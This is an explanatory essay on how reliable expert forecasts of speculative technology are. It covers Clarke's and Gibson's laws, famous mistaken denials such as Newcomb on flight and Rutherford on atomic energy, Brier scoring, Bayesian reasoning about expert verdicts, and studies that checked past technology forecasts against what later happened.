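# How reliable expert opinion is on speculative technology, when qualified experts disagree

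## What does it mean to ask whether experts are reliable about future technology?

Governments, companies and courts often ask scientists and engineers about technologies that do not yet exist. The answers are speculative technological claims, meaning claims about whether such a technology is possible, when it might arrive, what it would cost or what effects it would have. An expert is someone with recognised training or research in the relevant field, whether or not they are good at forecasting.

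Experts of equal standing often give opposite answers. Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work on the neural networks behind current AI. Forlini (2026) reported LeCun's view in October 2026 under the headline *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. The same year, Hinton told the BBC that a 10% estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI over the next ten years was not unreasonable, according to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

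When equally qualified experts disagree, a reader who cannot follow the technical arguments has little basis for choosing between them. The reader can still ask how accurate experts have been on similar questions. Answering that requires deciding carefully which questions count as similar and how to measure accuracy.

### Four kinds of claim

For AI to cause human extinction within ten years, machines able to do it would have to be possible, somebody would have to build them in that time, they would have to work well enough to overcome human defences, and everyone would have to die as a result. An expert can doubt any one of these and accept the rest. So it helps to separate four kinds of claim about a technology: whether it is possible, when it will arrive, what it will cost or achieve, and what its consequences will be.

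Arthur C. Clarke, the British science-fiction writer, collected cases of each, many of them in his 1962 essay "Hazards of Prophecy". The website Fabius Maximus has reprinted the essay in two parts, *Arthur C. Clarke warns us about bold confident predictions* (2017) and *Arthur C. Clarke*.

Whether a technology is possible depends on the laws of nature and on what known or discoverable means can do. One working machine is enough to refute a claim that something is impossible, as the Wright brothers' airplane did with the astronomer Simon Newcomb's claim about flight, but a claim that something is possible can't be refuted by waiting, however long nobody manages to build it.

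When a technology arrives depends on more than science. By 1819 the mathematician Charles Babbage had worked out the principles of automatic computing. He was right that such a machine could exist, but nobody could then cut gears precisely enough to complete his design, and computers based on his principles arrived only in the 1940s. Clarke thought that without the pressure of war, atomic energy might also have taken most of a century to harness after the discovery of fission. No physicist could have predicted that pressure from physics. Calling something "impossible" can also be a claim about timing. In 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime science, told senators that an intercontinental nuclear missile was impossible "for many years".

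The astronomer William Pickering is an example of an expert who misjudged cost and performance even though his arithmetic was sound. A few years after the first aeroplanes flew, he noted that the power an aircraft needs rises with the cube of its speed. If 30 horsepower gave 40 miles an hour, then 100 miles an hour would take 30 × 2.5³, or about 470 horsepower. He concluded that "with our present devices" aircraft had no hope of racing a train or a car. But his conclusion depended on the devices of the time, and he could not predict from the behaviour of drag what engine builders would achieve. Aeroplanes had reached 400 miles an hour before he died in 1938.

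Consequences depend on what people do with a thing once they have it. In a talk of about 1970 Clarke told of a chief engineer of the British Post Office who saw no need for the telephone in England, since the country had plenty of messenger boys. The engineer was not denying that the telephone worked. He took it for a substitute for something that already existed, and did not foresee that business and social life would rearrange themselves around it. Early sceptics of the motor car made a similar mistake when they pointed out that there were no roads outside the cities. (Clarke told these as cautionary stories, and they show how such errors happen, not how often.)

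Skill at one kind of claim therefore does not necessarily carry over to another. Experiments regularly correct a physicist's beliefs about what nature allows, but physicists get little feedback on how fast firms will invest or what customers will want. Clarke's own talk shows that one person's forecasts can be uneven. He described a home console with a screen, camera and keyboard that people would use to read any newspaper and exchange messages. Households later had something close to this, but it took decades, and he had expected it within ten years. He also thought that "ultra-intelligent machines" would probably exist by 2001. His forecast that large cities would be mere bones a century after that cannot be checked yet.

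### Calibration and the Brier score

Reliability has two parts when forecasts are given as probabilities. The first is calibration, the match between the stated probabilities and how often the events happen. For a well-calibrated forecaster, about 70% of the events given a 70% chance should happen. The second is the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones, which forecasting researchers usually call discrimination.

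A forecaster can be well calibrated without distinguishing likely successes from likely failures. Suppose that 30 out of 100 engineering projects will finish on time. One forecaster knows only this base rate (how often something has happened in comparable past cases) and gives every project a 30% chance. She is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone choose between projects. Her colleague gives 40 of the projects a 60% chance, and 24 of them finish on time. He gives the other 60 a 10% chance, and 6 of them finish on time. He is equally well calibrated, and his forecasts also help his client decide which projects to back.

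The Brier score, named after the American meteorologist Glenn Brier, combines both parts in a single number. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A small example uses three forecasts:

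| Forecast | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Yes (1) | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 |
| 60% | No (0) | (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 |
| 20% | No (0) | (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 |

The sum is 0.41 and the score is 0.41 ÷ 3, or about 0.137. Nearly all of that came from the 60% forecast. He still did better than a person who answered 50% to everything, who would score 0.25. The rule penalizes overconfidence heavily. Had he rounded his views to certainties (100%, 100% and 0%), he would have scored 0.333, worse than answering 50% throughout, even though he leaned the same way on every question. In the example of the 100 projects, the forecaster who always says 30% scores 0.21 and her colleague scores 0.15. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the whole gap is due to discrimination.

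Some researchers calculate scores by adding the squared differences for "yes" and "no" together, which doubles every figure, so a 0.30 in one study can equal a 0.15 in another. A fair comparison also needs the same questions, because a low score on easy questions is weaker evidence of skill than a middling score on hard ones.

Scoring also requires many forecasts with known outcomes, and the dispute between Hinton and LeCun offers none. "Zero concerns" describes an attitude, though a reader might translate it as a probability near 0%. If the catastrophe happened, nobody would be left to score the forecasts. If ten years pass without it, a forecast of 10% gets a penalty of 0.01 and a forecast of 0% gets none, a difference far too small to show who judged better.

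Hinton added in the BBC interview that nobody knows how to estimate the risk, and he described a related figure, a 10–20% chance of catastrophic harm, as more of a gut feeling than a scientific estimate, according to NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call*. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, has criticized Hinton on this point. "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific," he said, as quoted in Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather'* (2026). That fairly describes where the number comes from, but it applies equally to Huang's own view that there is virtually no chance of AI causing extinction by 2030, which no experiment has established either.

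One response is to look for people with a good record on questions that have already resolved. Superforecasters are people whom researchers have selected for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, usually on short-range political and economic questions. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues gave the name to roughly the top 2% of their forecasters in a tournament that a US intelligence research agency began in 2011. Superforecasters often lack the experts' training in the technology concerned, but experts usually have no measured forecasting record. Neither training nor a good record guarantees accuracy about a machine that may be decades away.

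### Clarke's first law

Two sayings sum up popular distrust of experts on future technology, but they have different implications. Clarke's is the older as a named law. It comes from his book *Profiles of the Future* (1962), which began in 1961 as a series of essays for *Playboy*, according to his 1999 foreword, reproduced in *Quotes* (2025), a blogger's selection from the book.

"Hazards of Prophecy" divides bad predictions into two classes. A failure of nerve occurs when a forecaster has all the relevant facts but cannot see, or will not accept, the conclusion they point to. Clarke put Newcomb here, since the basic facts of aeronautics were already in print. A failure of imagination occurs when a forecaster handles the known facts correctly, but the vital ones are still undiscovered and he does not allow that they might exist. Clarke thought this "less blameworthy", citing the philosopher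 Auguste Comte, who ruled out ever knowing what the stars are made of, which the spectroscope later revealed. Clarke later used "failure of imagination" more loosely for the case of the Post Office engineer and his messenger boys, in which the engineer was wrong about consequences rather than possibility.

Clarke's law appears in his discussion of imagination, after a passage on the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who had mocked the idea of harnessing atomic energy. Clarke wrote, "When a distinguished but elderly scientist states that something is possible ..." He explained that too much knowledge can hinder imagination, so a leading expert may be poor at predicting the future of their own field. He jokingly defined "elderly" as over thirty in physics, mathematics and astronautics, and said that in other disciplines senile decay is sometimes postponed to the forties. Anyone who tests the law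 therefore has to choose a more sensible definition.

Clarke at first called it "Clarke's Law". The numbering came later, with a French translation and a revised edition of 1973, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Clarke's Laws*. The same entry gives a corollary that the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov proposed in 1977: when the lay public rallies with great fervour to an idea that the elderly scientists denounce, the scientists are probably right after all.

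Taken literally, Clarke's law has the odd implication that nearly every technology put to eminent scientists is possible. Suppose, purely for illustration, that "almost certainly" right means 99% and "very probably" wrong means 90%. A technology that the scientist calls possible then has a 99% chance of being possible, and one that he calls impossible has a 90% chance. Whatever his mix of verdicts, between 90% and 99% of the technologies he judges must be possible, and his verdict would change the probability by only nine percentage points. The law also covers only possibility, so it doesn't help predict dates, costs or effects.

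### Gibson's law

Gibson's law, "For every PhD there is an equal and opposite PhD", is a play on Newton's third law of motion. In 1980 the advertising scholar Ivan Preston recorded an early use of it by Fletcher Waller, who had quoted what he called "Gibson's Rule" while representing the food company General Mills in a US Federal Trade Commission rulemaking on advertising to children. Preston thought it summed up a real problem, since opposing sides gave the commission opposite accounts of consumers and of the research.

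Lawyers use the saying about rival expert witnesses. In an adversarial trial, each party picks its own expert and can look for another if it dislikes the first one's opinion. When two experts contradict each other in court, their disagreement may therefore reflect how they were chosen more than how opinion is divided in the field. A US Army Corps of Engineers analyst who repeated the saying at a 1983 symposium gave it a gentler reading, that professionals should know the limits of their expertise.

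Who Gibson was remains unclear. Members of the American Dialect Society's mailing list tried to trace the saying in July 2025, after mr_peter_morris (2025), in *For every expert there is an equal and opposite witness*, pointed out that the name is given without saying who Gibson was. People have also credited the saying to Clarke himself, as a fourth law, and to the novelist Jasper Fforde, whose 2011 book is far too late to be the source. Zimmer (2025), in the same thread, found a lecture published in 1981 that credits Charles Fort, the American collector of strange phenomena.

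The firmest evidence on the saying's origin comes from *For every expert there is an equal and opposite witness* (O'Toole, 2025). A 1913 rhetoric textbook already contains the idea that for every expert witness on one side, another can usually be found on the other. The "equal and opposite" wording, with "expert" in place of "PhD", appears in a 1974 negotiation manual by Chester Karrass, who named the law after himself. O'Toole described this as the earliest full match so far. Clarke used the line in 1998 but labelled it folklore.

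William Gibson, the science-fiction novelist, is a separate case. A collection of adages on the Effective Altruism Forum, *list of my favorite named adages aphorisms dictums laws*, lists the remark usually credited to him, that the future is already here, separately as "Gibson's Principle". His first novel came out in 1984, four years after Preston's article.

If Gibson's law were literally true, expert opinion would cancel out. Suppose a reader starts at even odds and one expert's "yes" should double them. An equal and opposite expert's "no" would halve them again, returning her to where she began. No field could have a majority view, let alone a consensus. She would also learn nothing from finding that a qualified person dissents, since every claim, true or false, would have a dissenter.

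Both laws could be true. Experts would then split evenly over whether a given technology is possible, and those who said yes would nearly always be right. On every other kind of claim, neither side would be more credible. A reader who accepted both laws could conclude that AI is able to kill everyone, because Hinton thinks it possible, but would have no reason to prefer his 10% estimate to 1% or 50%.

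## How often are experts wrong when they call a technology impossible?

The belief that experts are usually wrong when they call something impossible rests on a few famous mistakes, and what the experts said is often narrower than the version people repeat. An expert who calls a machine impossible may mean that the laws of nature forbid it, that nobody could make a useful one with the means available, or that it is a long way off. Clarke's law applies only to the first of these claims.

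### Newcomb and the flying machine

In September 1901, Simon Newcomb, then one of the best-known American astronomers, wrote an article about flight for *McClure's Magazine* titled *Is the Airship Coming?* He declined to answer with a flat "no" because he expected readers to accuse him of setting limits to invention and remind him of philosophers who had been wrong before. But he argued that a machine able to carry even one man from place to place would require some new metal or some new force.

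Newcomb's main argument was that doubling every dimension of a flying machine raises its weight eightfold (2³) but its wing area only fourfold (2²), so each square foot of wing has to carry twice the load. A small machine therefore flies more easily than a large one of the same design. He expected a watchmaker to build the first successful flyer, and expected it to carry nothing heavier than an insect.

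Simon Newcomb returned to the subject of flight in *The Independent* on 22 October 1903, according to Today in Science History. A later chapter in his essay collection, *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields*, draws on that article and his earlier one. In the chapter, he said he thought it had been demonstrated, as completely as any physical fact, that no combination of known substances, machinery and forces could let people fly long distances. The Wright brothers made their first powered flight on 17 December 1903, eight weeks after the *Independent* article, in a machine built from wood and cloth with a petrol engine.

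Newcomb had argued that flight was impractical with known means, but he left open whether it was possible. In the same chapter he wrote that natural forces discovered in the twentieth century might carry people between continents far faster than a bird. His mistake was smaller than the legend suggests, but he was still wrong, because the Wrights needed no new metal or force.

Newcomb's rule about weight and wing area was correct, but it applies only to machines of the same shape, and he knew this. Alexander Graham Bell had pointed out that an inventor could change the design instead of enlarging it. Newcomb conceded the point, asked how anyone would combine the lift of many small machines, and took it no further. He also thought that a pilot who stopped would fall "a dead mass", although he could see that birds land. These were engineering problems, and his work in astronomy had given him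 no special experience with them.

### Rutherford, Szilard and Fermi

Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, spoke to the British Association in Leicester on 11 September 1933. *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), the account in the journal *Nature*, reported that he warned those who looked for sources of power in atomic transmutations that such expectations were "the merest moonshine". *Splitting of the Atom* (1933), a wire report printed in New Zealand's Otago Daily Times, reported that he said experiments had proved these hopes to be moonshine. Both are journalists' summaries, so his exact words are uncertain.

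Physicists at the time were firing protons from accelerators at light nuclei. Each nucleus that split gave out energy, but most of the protons missed, and the apparatus used far more energy than the reactions released. Rutherford's remark was right about that method. He also knew how much energy the atom held. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* describes him as fearing its release before the world's peoples had learned to live in peace. He was denying that releasing it was practical, but as Clarke observed, he did not allow for the chance that somebody would find a reaction that released more energy than it took to start.

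According to *utopia on the sidewalk* (2008), Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London as a refugee, read about the speech in *The Times* late the next morning in the foyer of the Imperial Hotel. He had his idea that afternoon at a street corner by Russell Square, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary*. A neutron has no electric charge, so a nucleus does not repel it. If a nucleus struck by one neutron released two, those could strike two more nuclei and release four, then eight. After 80 doublings there would be more than 10²⁴ neutrons, about the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium.

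The first chain reaction ran on 2 December 1942, more than nine years after the speech in which Rutherford dismissed atomic energy, though people sometimes tell the story as if it arrived the next day. Szilard had a mechanism but did not know of an element in which it would work, and he patented the chain reaction in 1934 without any evidence that one was possible, as TheArticle's *How the Allies got the bomb first* notes. He was apparently ready to give up the patent in December 1938, since a note to his *Reminiscences* records that in January 1939 he cancelled a letter from that December and reinstated the patent. In between, he had learned that uranium nuclei split when neutrons hit them.

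Enrico Fermi, who led the team that built the first nuclear reactor, had been doubtful too. According to *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It*, the physicist Isidor Rabi asked him about chain reactions on Szilard's behalf, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Asked to explain, Fermi said he meant that there was a remote possibility, which he put at 10%. Rabi objected that 10% is not remote.

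A 10% forecast of something that then happens gets a Brier score of 0.81, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. But well-calibrated 10% forecasts come true one time in ten, so a single case cannot show whether Fermi was badly wrong or unlucky. His first answer, "Nuts!", conveyed that estimate poorly, because few people would take it to mean a 10% chance.

### Space travel

Clarke complained that distinguished scientists made fun of would-be astronauts for years after others had worked out the basic equations of space travel. The best-known example is Richard Woolley, who became Britain's Astronomer Royal at the start of 1956 and told reporters that space travel was "utter bilge". *Time* magazine's quotations from him that January show that he thought it impractical because of the cost. He doubted that anybody would ever put up enough money, and he thought we would learn more if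 astronomers spent the same sum on telescopes. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite 21 months later. Woolley may have been right about the scientific value of telescopes, but he did not foresee that governments would pay for rockets for military and political reasons.

### What the famous cases can prove

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, uses the flight and nuclear cases to argue that leading experts can miss a technology that is about to arrive. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, makes the same argument in his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. Both also cite Wilbur Wright, who recalled in 1908 that he had told his brother in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years. Wright was the person best placed to know whether flight was near, and he proved himself wrong within about two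 years. However, he made the remark privately after a discouraging season and retold it when he was famous.

Such a list is weak evidence of how often experts are wrong, because its cases were chosen for being blunders. Experts have made so many predictions that someone looking for four good blunders would find them if experts were wrong 99% of the time, and probably also if they were wrong 1% of the time. Four cases drawn at random would be much stronger evidence.

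Hand-picked cases can still set a minimum for how often experts are surprised. If only about a hundred technologies have mattered as much as flight and nuclear energy, and two of them surprised most experts, then the rate is at least 2%. That is enough to show that a leading scientist's "never" doesn't settle the matter, but far too low to show that the scientist is "very probably wrong".

Rutherford's dismissal helped to set Szilard thinking, so the close timing was less of a coincidence than it seems. One could argue that this makes his error less surprising. Logically, the opposite conclusion seems at least as reasonable to me, because a forecaster whose denial can prompt someone to disprove it has one more way to be wrong.

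Ord also suggests that Rutherford may have been deliberately misleading because he feared what the energy might do. If so, the speech is poor evidence about his judgement, but it is a reason to distrust public denials from people who don't want anyone to try to develop the technology.

### Denials that held up

A fair count would also include the denials that turned out to be right, which rarely make good stories. In 1775 the Paris Academy of Sciences announced that it would stop examining proposals for perpetual-motion machines. A machine that did work forever without a source of energy would violate the conservation of energy, and nobody has built one since.

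Newcomb also correctly rejected some ideas in his articles. He recalled that Congress had paid for a party to go to Texas and try to bring down rain by exploding dynamite in the sky. Enthusiasts had ridiculed the scientists who called the attempt absurd, but Newcomb sided with the scientists. He also dismissed a plan to make a balloon by pumping the air out of a thin hollow shell, because no known substance could withstand the pressure outside. His overall record is mixed and includes one very famous error.

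Cold fusion is a more recent case. In March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature in a tabletop cell. Other laboratories could not reliably reproduce the result, and within a year most physicists had rejected it, but Clarke had not. In *Remembering Sir Arthur C. Clarke, 1917-2008*, Graham Collins described visiting Clarke with other *Scientific American* editors in October 1999. Clarke, then 81, gently scolded them for not taking cold fusion seriously enough, and still believed that the few remaining researchers might make a revolutionary discovery.

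According to Clarke's own law, a distinguished and elderly man who calls something possible is almost certainly right. Clarke called cold fusion possible, yet nearly four decades after it was announced there is still no working device. That does not prove that one is impossible, but the physicists who rejected cold fusion have so far been more accurate than Clarke.

### Clarke's law and Bayes' rule

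A reader can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much an expert's verdict should change their mind. The calculation requires three numbers: how likely the technology seemed before the expert spoke (the prior), how often experts call a technology impossible when it later arrives, and how often they do so when it never arrives. Nobody has measured these, so the figures here are only illustrative.

Suppose that 30% of proposed technologies eventually arrive. Experts say "impossible" of 80% of those that never arrive and of 20% of those that do. Out of 1,000 proposals, the verdicts would fall like this:

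| Expert's verdict | Arrives | Never arrives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Impossible" | 60 | 560 | 620 |
| "Possible" | 240 | 140 | 380 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

When experts call a technology impossible, it arrives anyway in 60 of 620 cases, or about 10%. Their verdict is useful because it lowers the chance that the technology will arrive from 30% to about 10%. Even with this accuracy, the experts make 60 mistakes, more than enough to fill a book of failed predictions.

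For Clarke's law to hold, most of the technologies in the top row would have to arrive. Let *p* be the prior, *a* the rate at which experts say "impossible" of things that arrive, and *b* the rate for things that never do. Bayes' rule in its odds form is then:

odds of arrival after "impossible" = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [a ÷ b]

The expert is probably wrong only if these odds exceed 1, so *a* ÷ *b* must be greater than (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*. Whenever the prior is below one half, the right-hand side is greater than 1, so *a* must be larger than *b*, which means experts would have to say "impossible" more often of things that do arrive than of things that don't. With a prior of 30%, they would have to say it 2.3 times as often, or 21 times as often if "very probably wrong" means 90%. Experts like that would do worse than chance, and a reader could make excellent predictions by reversing their verdicts.

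A better argument in Clarke's defence is that experts tend to speak out against proposed technologies that have serious supporters and some progress behind them, and these may arrive far more often than 30% of the time. If 80% of them arrived, the same experts would be wrong in half of their denials. But for 90% of their denials to be wrong, about 97% of the technologies they judge would have to arrive. Selection can also lower the share that arrive, since patent examiners and physics departments receive plenty of proposals with no merit.

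Selection also affects which denials people remember. Suppose historians preserve half of the 60 mistaken denials in the table and only 1% of the 560 correct ones. Their collection would hold 30 mistaken denials and about 6 correct ones, so 84% of the experts in it would be wrong. Clarke's law would then look like a fact of observation, as he called it, even though the experts had been right nine times out of ten.

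This test counts the technologies that arrive, but the law is about which ones are possible. Some of the 560 that never arrive may be possible but too expensive or unwanted. If many are, experts who call them impossible are wrong more often than the table implies, and no record of what people have built could show this.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

Some denials come as a very small number instead of the word "impossible". Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, asked what a reader should make of a scientific report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Their answer is that the figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then:

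P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The report gives only P(X | A), the probability of the catastrophe X if the argument A is sound. In the worked example, this is one in a billion. The argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The total risk is therefore just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed. When experts call X impossible, they set P(X | A) to zero, but P(X) can still be well above zero because their argument may be wrong.

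The chance that an argument is flawed may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cited an estimate that 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also distinguished between flaws in an argument's theory, in the model that applies the theory to a case, and in the calculation. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old rested on a flawed theory, because nobody then knew about radioactive heating. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8.

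The same distinction applies to the famous denials. Newcomb's theory was sound, but his model was too narrow because it assumed that a large machine must copy the shape of a small one. Rutherford's view was reasonable for the reactions he knew, which did not include fission. The argument against perpetual motion is much less likely to be flawed than one based on a particular design or on the reactions known at the time, because it depends on a law that physicists have tested in many kinds of experiment.

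Ord and colleagues tested their argument mainly on particle accelerators. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York, physicists calculated that the risk of its producing a dangerous form of matter was below two in a billion per year. The calculation took around 30 steps. If each step had only a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed, which is far higher than the risk it was meant to measure. The argument did contain a flaw, because it relied partly on the Earth and Moon having survived natural collisions of the same kind. In 2005, after the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that anyone alive to do the calculation must live on a planet that survived, however high the risk. Their corrected estimate was even lower, below one in a trillion per year.

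*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that a black hole from CERN's Large Hadron Collider would destroy the Earth. No human argument is reliable enough to support a number that small. Reason's *A 1-in-1,000 Chance of Gotterdammerung* reports that when Ord presented his analysis, Mangano objected that one could apply a one-in-a-thousand chance of error "to everything". Ord replied that the analysis should apply only to experiments that threaten humanity's existence.

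Mangano's objection has some merit, because the result depends heavily on P(X | not A), the probability of catastrophe if the safety argument fails, and there are hardly ever data for it. A mistake in a safety report does not make the disaster likely. If the catastrophe in the worked example had only a one-in-a-billion chance even when the argument failed, the total would stay at one in a billion. Ord and colleagues accepted that this term is the hardest to estimate. They also addressed the worry that their method would forbid dropping a pencil. Because there is no plausible way for a pencil to destroy the world, they argued, not dropping it seems just as dangerous as dropping it. Using independent arguments can also reduce the problem. Mangano's safety paper with Steven Giddings used three lines of defence, so that the later ones would still count if the first failed.

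The formula matters much less when the stated probability is already substantial. Ord and colleagues gave an example in which the estimate moves only from 10% to 10.001%. The probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are usually substantial, and *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) calls them "very far from tiny". Doubt about the argument undermines an expert's estimate of zero risk more than it undermines an estimate of 10%.

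### Does it matter that the scientist is elderly?

Newcomb was 68 when he wrote his second article and Rutherford was 62 when he dismissed atomic power as moonshine, which fits Clarke's picture of the elderly scientist. But Woolley was 49, Fermi was 37 and Wilbur Wright was 34. Clarke jokingly defined "elderly" in physics as over thirty, but that would also include Szilard, who was 35 when he thought of the chain reaction.

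One study bears on the question indirectly. In a 1978 paper in *Science*, David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond examined how readily British scientists accepted evolution after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. Older scientists were somewhat slower to come round, but age explained less than 10% of the variation in whether scientists accepted it.

In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin studied what happened to research fields in the life sciences after an eminent scientist died while still active. The scientist's collaborators published less in the field, and outsiders published more, often drawing on different earlier work and producing heavily cited papers. This suggests that a dominant scientist can discourage newcomers, perhaps at any age and without ever calling anything impossible.

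Neither study asked scientists to judge technologies that did not yet exist. To test the "elderly" part of Clarke's law, researchers would need judgments from older and younger scientists on the same set of proposals, including the many that failed.

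## How accurate have experts been about when technologies arrive and what they cost?

Later checking every forecast on a complete list can show how often experts are wrong, which a collection of famous blunders cannot. Researchers have done this for several lists, mostly of forecasts about when a technology would arrive or what it would cost.

### One hundred forecasts for the year 2000

Herman Kahn was a nuclear strategist who became one of the most prominent futurists of his time. In 1967 he and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 technical innovations they considered "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century". For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Richard Albright asked eight experts from industry and universities to rate each forecast independently from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"), with 3 meaning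 it had not happened yet. He counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower.

The panel judged about 45 of the 100 forecasts correct. It gave some of its best ratings to the business use of computers and to satellites that broadcast directly to homes, and some of its worst to human hibernation and to mining with nuclear explosives. Albright also sorted the forecasts into nine fields. About 80% of those in computers and communication were correct, compared with 50% or less in every other field.

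It is hard to say whether 45% is a good result. Luke Muehlhauser, who was studying long-range forecasts for a grantmaking foundation, pointed out that nobody in 1967 had asked other experts how likely the same 100 innovations were. If most of the innovations seemed unlikely at the time, 45% would be impressive. But he argued in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (2016) that the forecasters' confidence can still be checked.

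Kahn and Wiener gave no probability for any single forecast, so it has to be inferred from what they wrote. They said a responsible person could argue for "a great likelihood" of each of the 100 innovations on their first list by 2000, and that they would probably agree in 90–95% of cases. They rated the 25 "less likely" innovations on a second list as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. The top of that range is odds of five to one in favor, or a probability of 83%. If everything on the first list was more likely than everything on the second, each of the 100 forecasts had a probability above 83%, and at least 83 of them should have come true.

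On this reading, Kahn and Wiener were badly overconfident. Giving all 100 forecasts a 90% chance would produce a Brier score of 0.45, far worse than the 0.25 from giving each a 50% chance. A more charitable reading takes "a great likelihood" to mean something like 65–90%, but even 65% is well above the 45% of forecasts that came true. They also said that they were not trying to predict any particular aspect of the future, which is hard to reconcile with a list of things they called very likely.

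### Whether and when

Kahn and Wiener's predictions only had to come true by 2000, whereas Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, studied forecasts that named a year. They recorded nine attributes of each forecast, including its method, its time horizon, the technology's maturity and complexity, and the type of publication it appeared in. Only method and time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods, such as extending a numerical trend, were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones.

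A forecast counted as a success if the event happened within 30% of the time horizon on either side of the predicted year. For a forecast made in 2000 about 2010, that was between 2007 and 2013. About 38–39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of those 11 or more years ahead. The rule allows more leeway for longer-range forecasts (six years either way for a 20-year forecast, but about seven months for a two-year one), so a stricter test doesn't explain the drop.

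Fye and colleagues compared forecasting methods and concluded that experts are best at predicting whether an event will occur, while quantitative methods are best at predicting when. Asking experts produced the most forecasts whose events eventually took place. This may be because judging whether something is possible takes different knowledge from judging when it will happen. But the experts may also have chosen safer events to forecast, and the study could not give every method the same list.

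Fye and colleagues found that forecasts of when a technology would arrive were as likely to be too late as too early, although forecasters are often accused of expecting everything too soon. A reader therefore can't correct an expert's date simply by adding ten years.

New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes a study that began as a project for the US Defense Department. An expanded 2012 version collected 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents, and the analysts could check 1,055 of them against later evidence. Six of the eight forecasting methods beat a theoretical random guess. But the analysts couldn't build a model that predicted which forecasts would be accurate, so a forecast's method, time horizon and subject still leave most of its accuracy unexplained.

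### Why one study finds 14% and another 76%

Kott and Perconti reached a much more favourable result in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018). They took 81 statements about the military technology of 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, including a think-tank report, a magazine article and a war novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the statements they felt qualified to judge from 0 ("not true at all") to 1 ("entirely true"), and the average was 0.76. Kott and Perconti repeated the claim in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025) as "76% or better", depending on the definition of an accurate forecast.

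Measured accuracy depends heavily on how a successful forecast is defined. Kott and Perconti counted a technology as available if, by 2020, any technologically developed country had a tested prototype, a product for sale or a system in even experimental use. They reasoned that armies often wait for a war before they buy, and that an engineer should not be marked down for failing to foresee a war. A weapon forecast in 1996 for 2020 would therefore count as a success if it had appeared in 2005, but as a failure under the 30% rule, because it came before 2013.

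| Study | Forecasts | Years ahead | What counted as right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations | 33 | Panel's average rating of 2 or better | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | Dated events | 11 or more | Within 30% of the horizon, early or late | 14% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies | 20–30 | Working system anywhere by 2020, with part marks | 76% |

These percentages measure different things, and none of them is a general accuracy rate for technology experts. Most of the gap between 14% and 76% could come from the scoring rules and the choice of forecasts. Kott and Perconti's scoring was generous in some ways. Both worked for the US Army Research Laboratory, and their judges were also Army employees. The scoring was strict in other ways, because Kott and Perconti turned forecasts of the form "it is possible, if research succeeds" into flat predictions.

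The sources sometimes contradicted one another. One predicted laser weapons on combat aircraft, while another predicted none on any air or ground platform. About one of two such forecasts will be right whatever happens, so their combined score is a poor measure of how well the field understood lasers.

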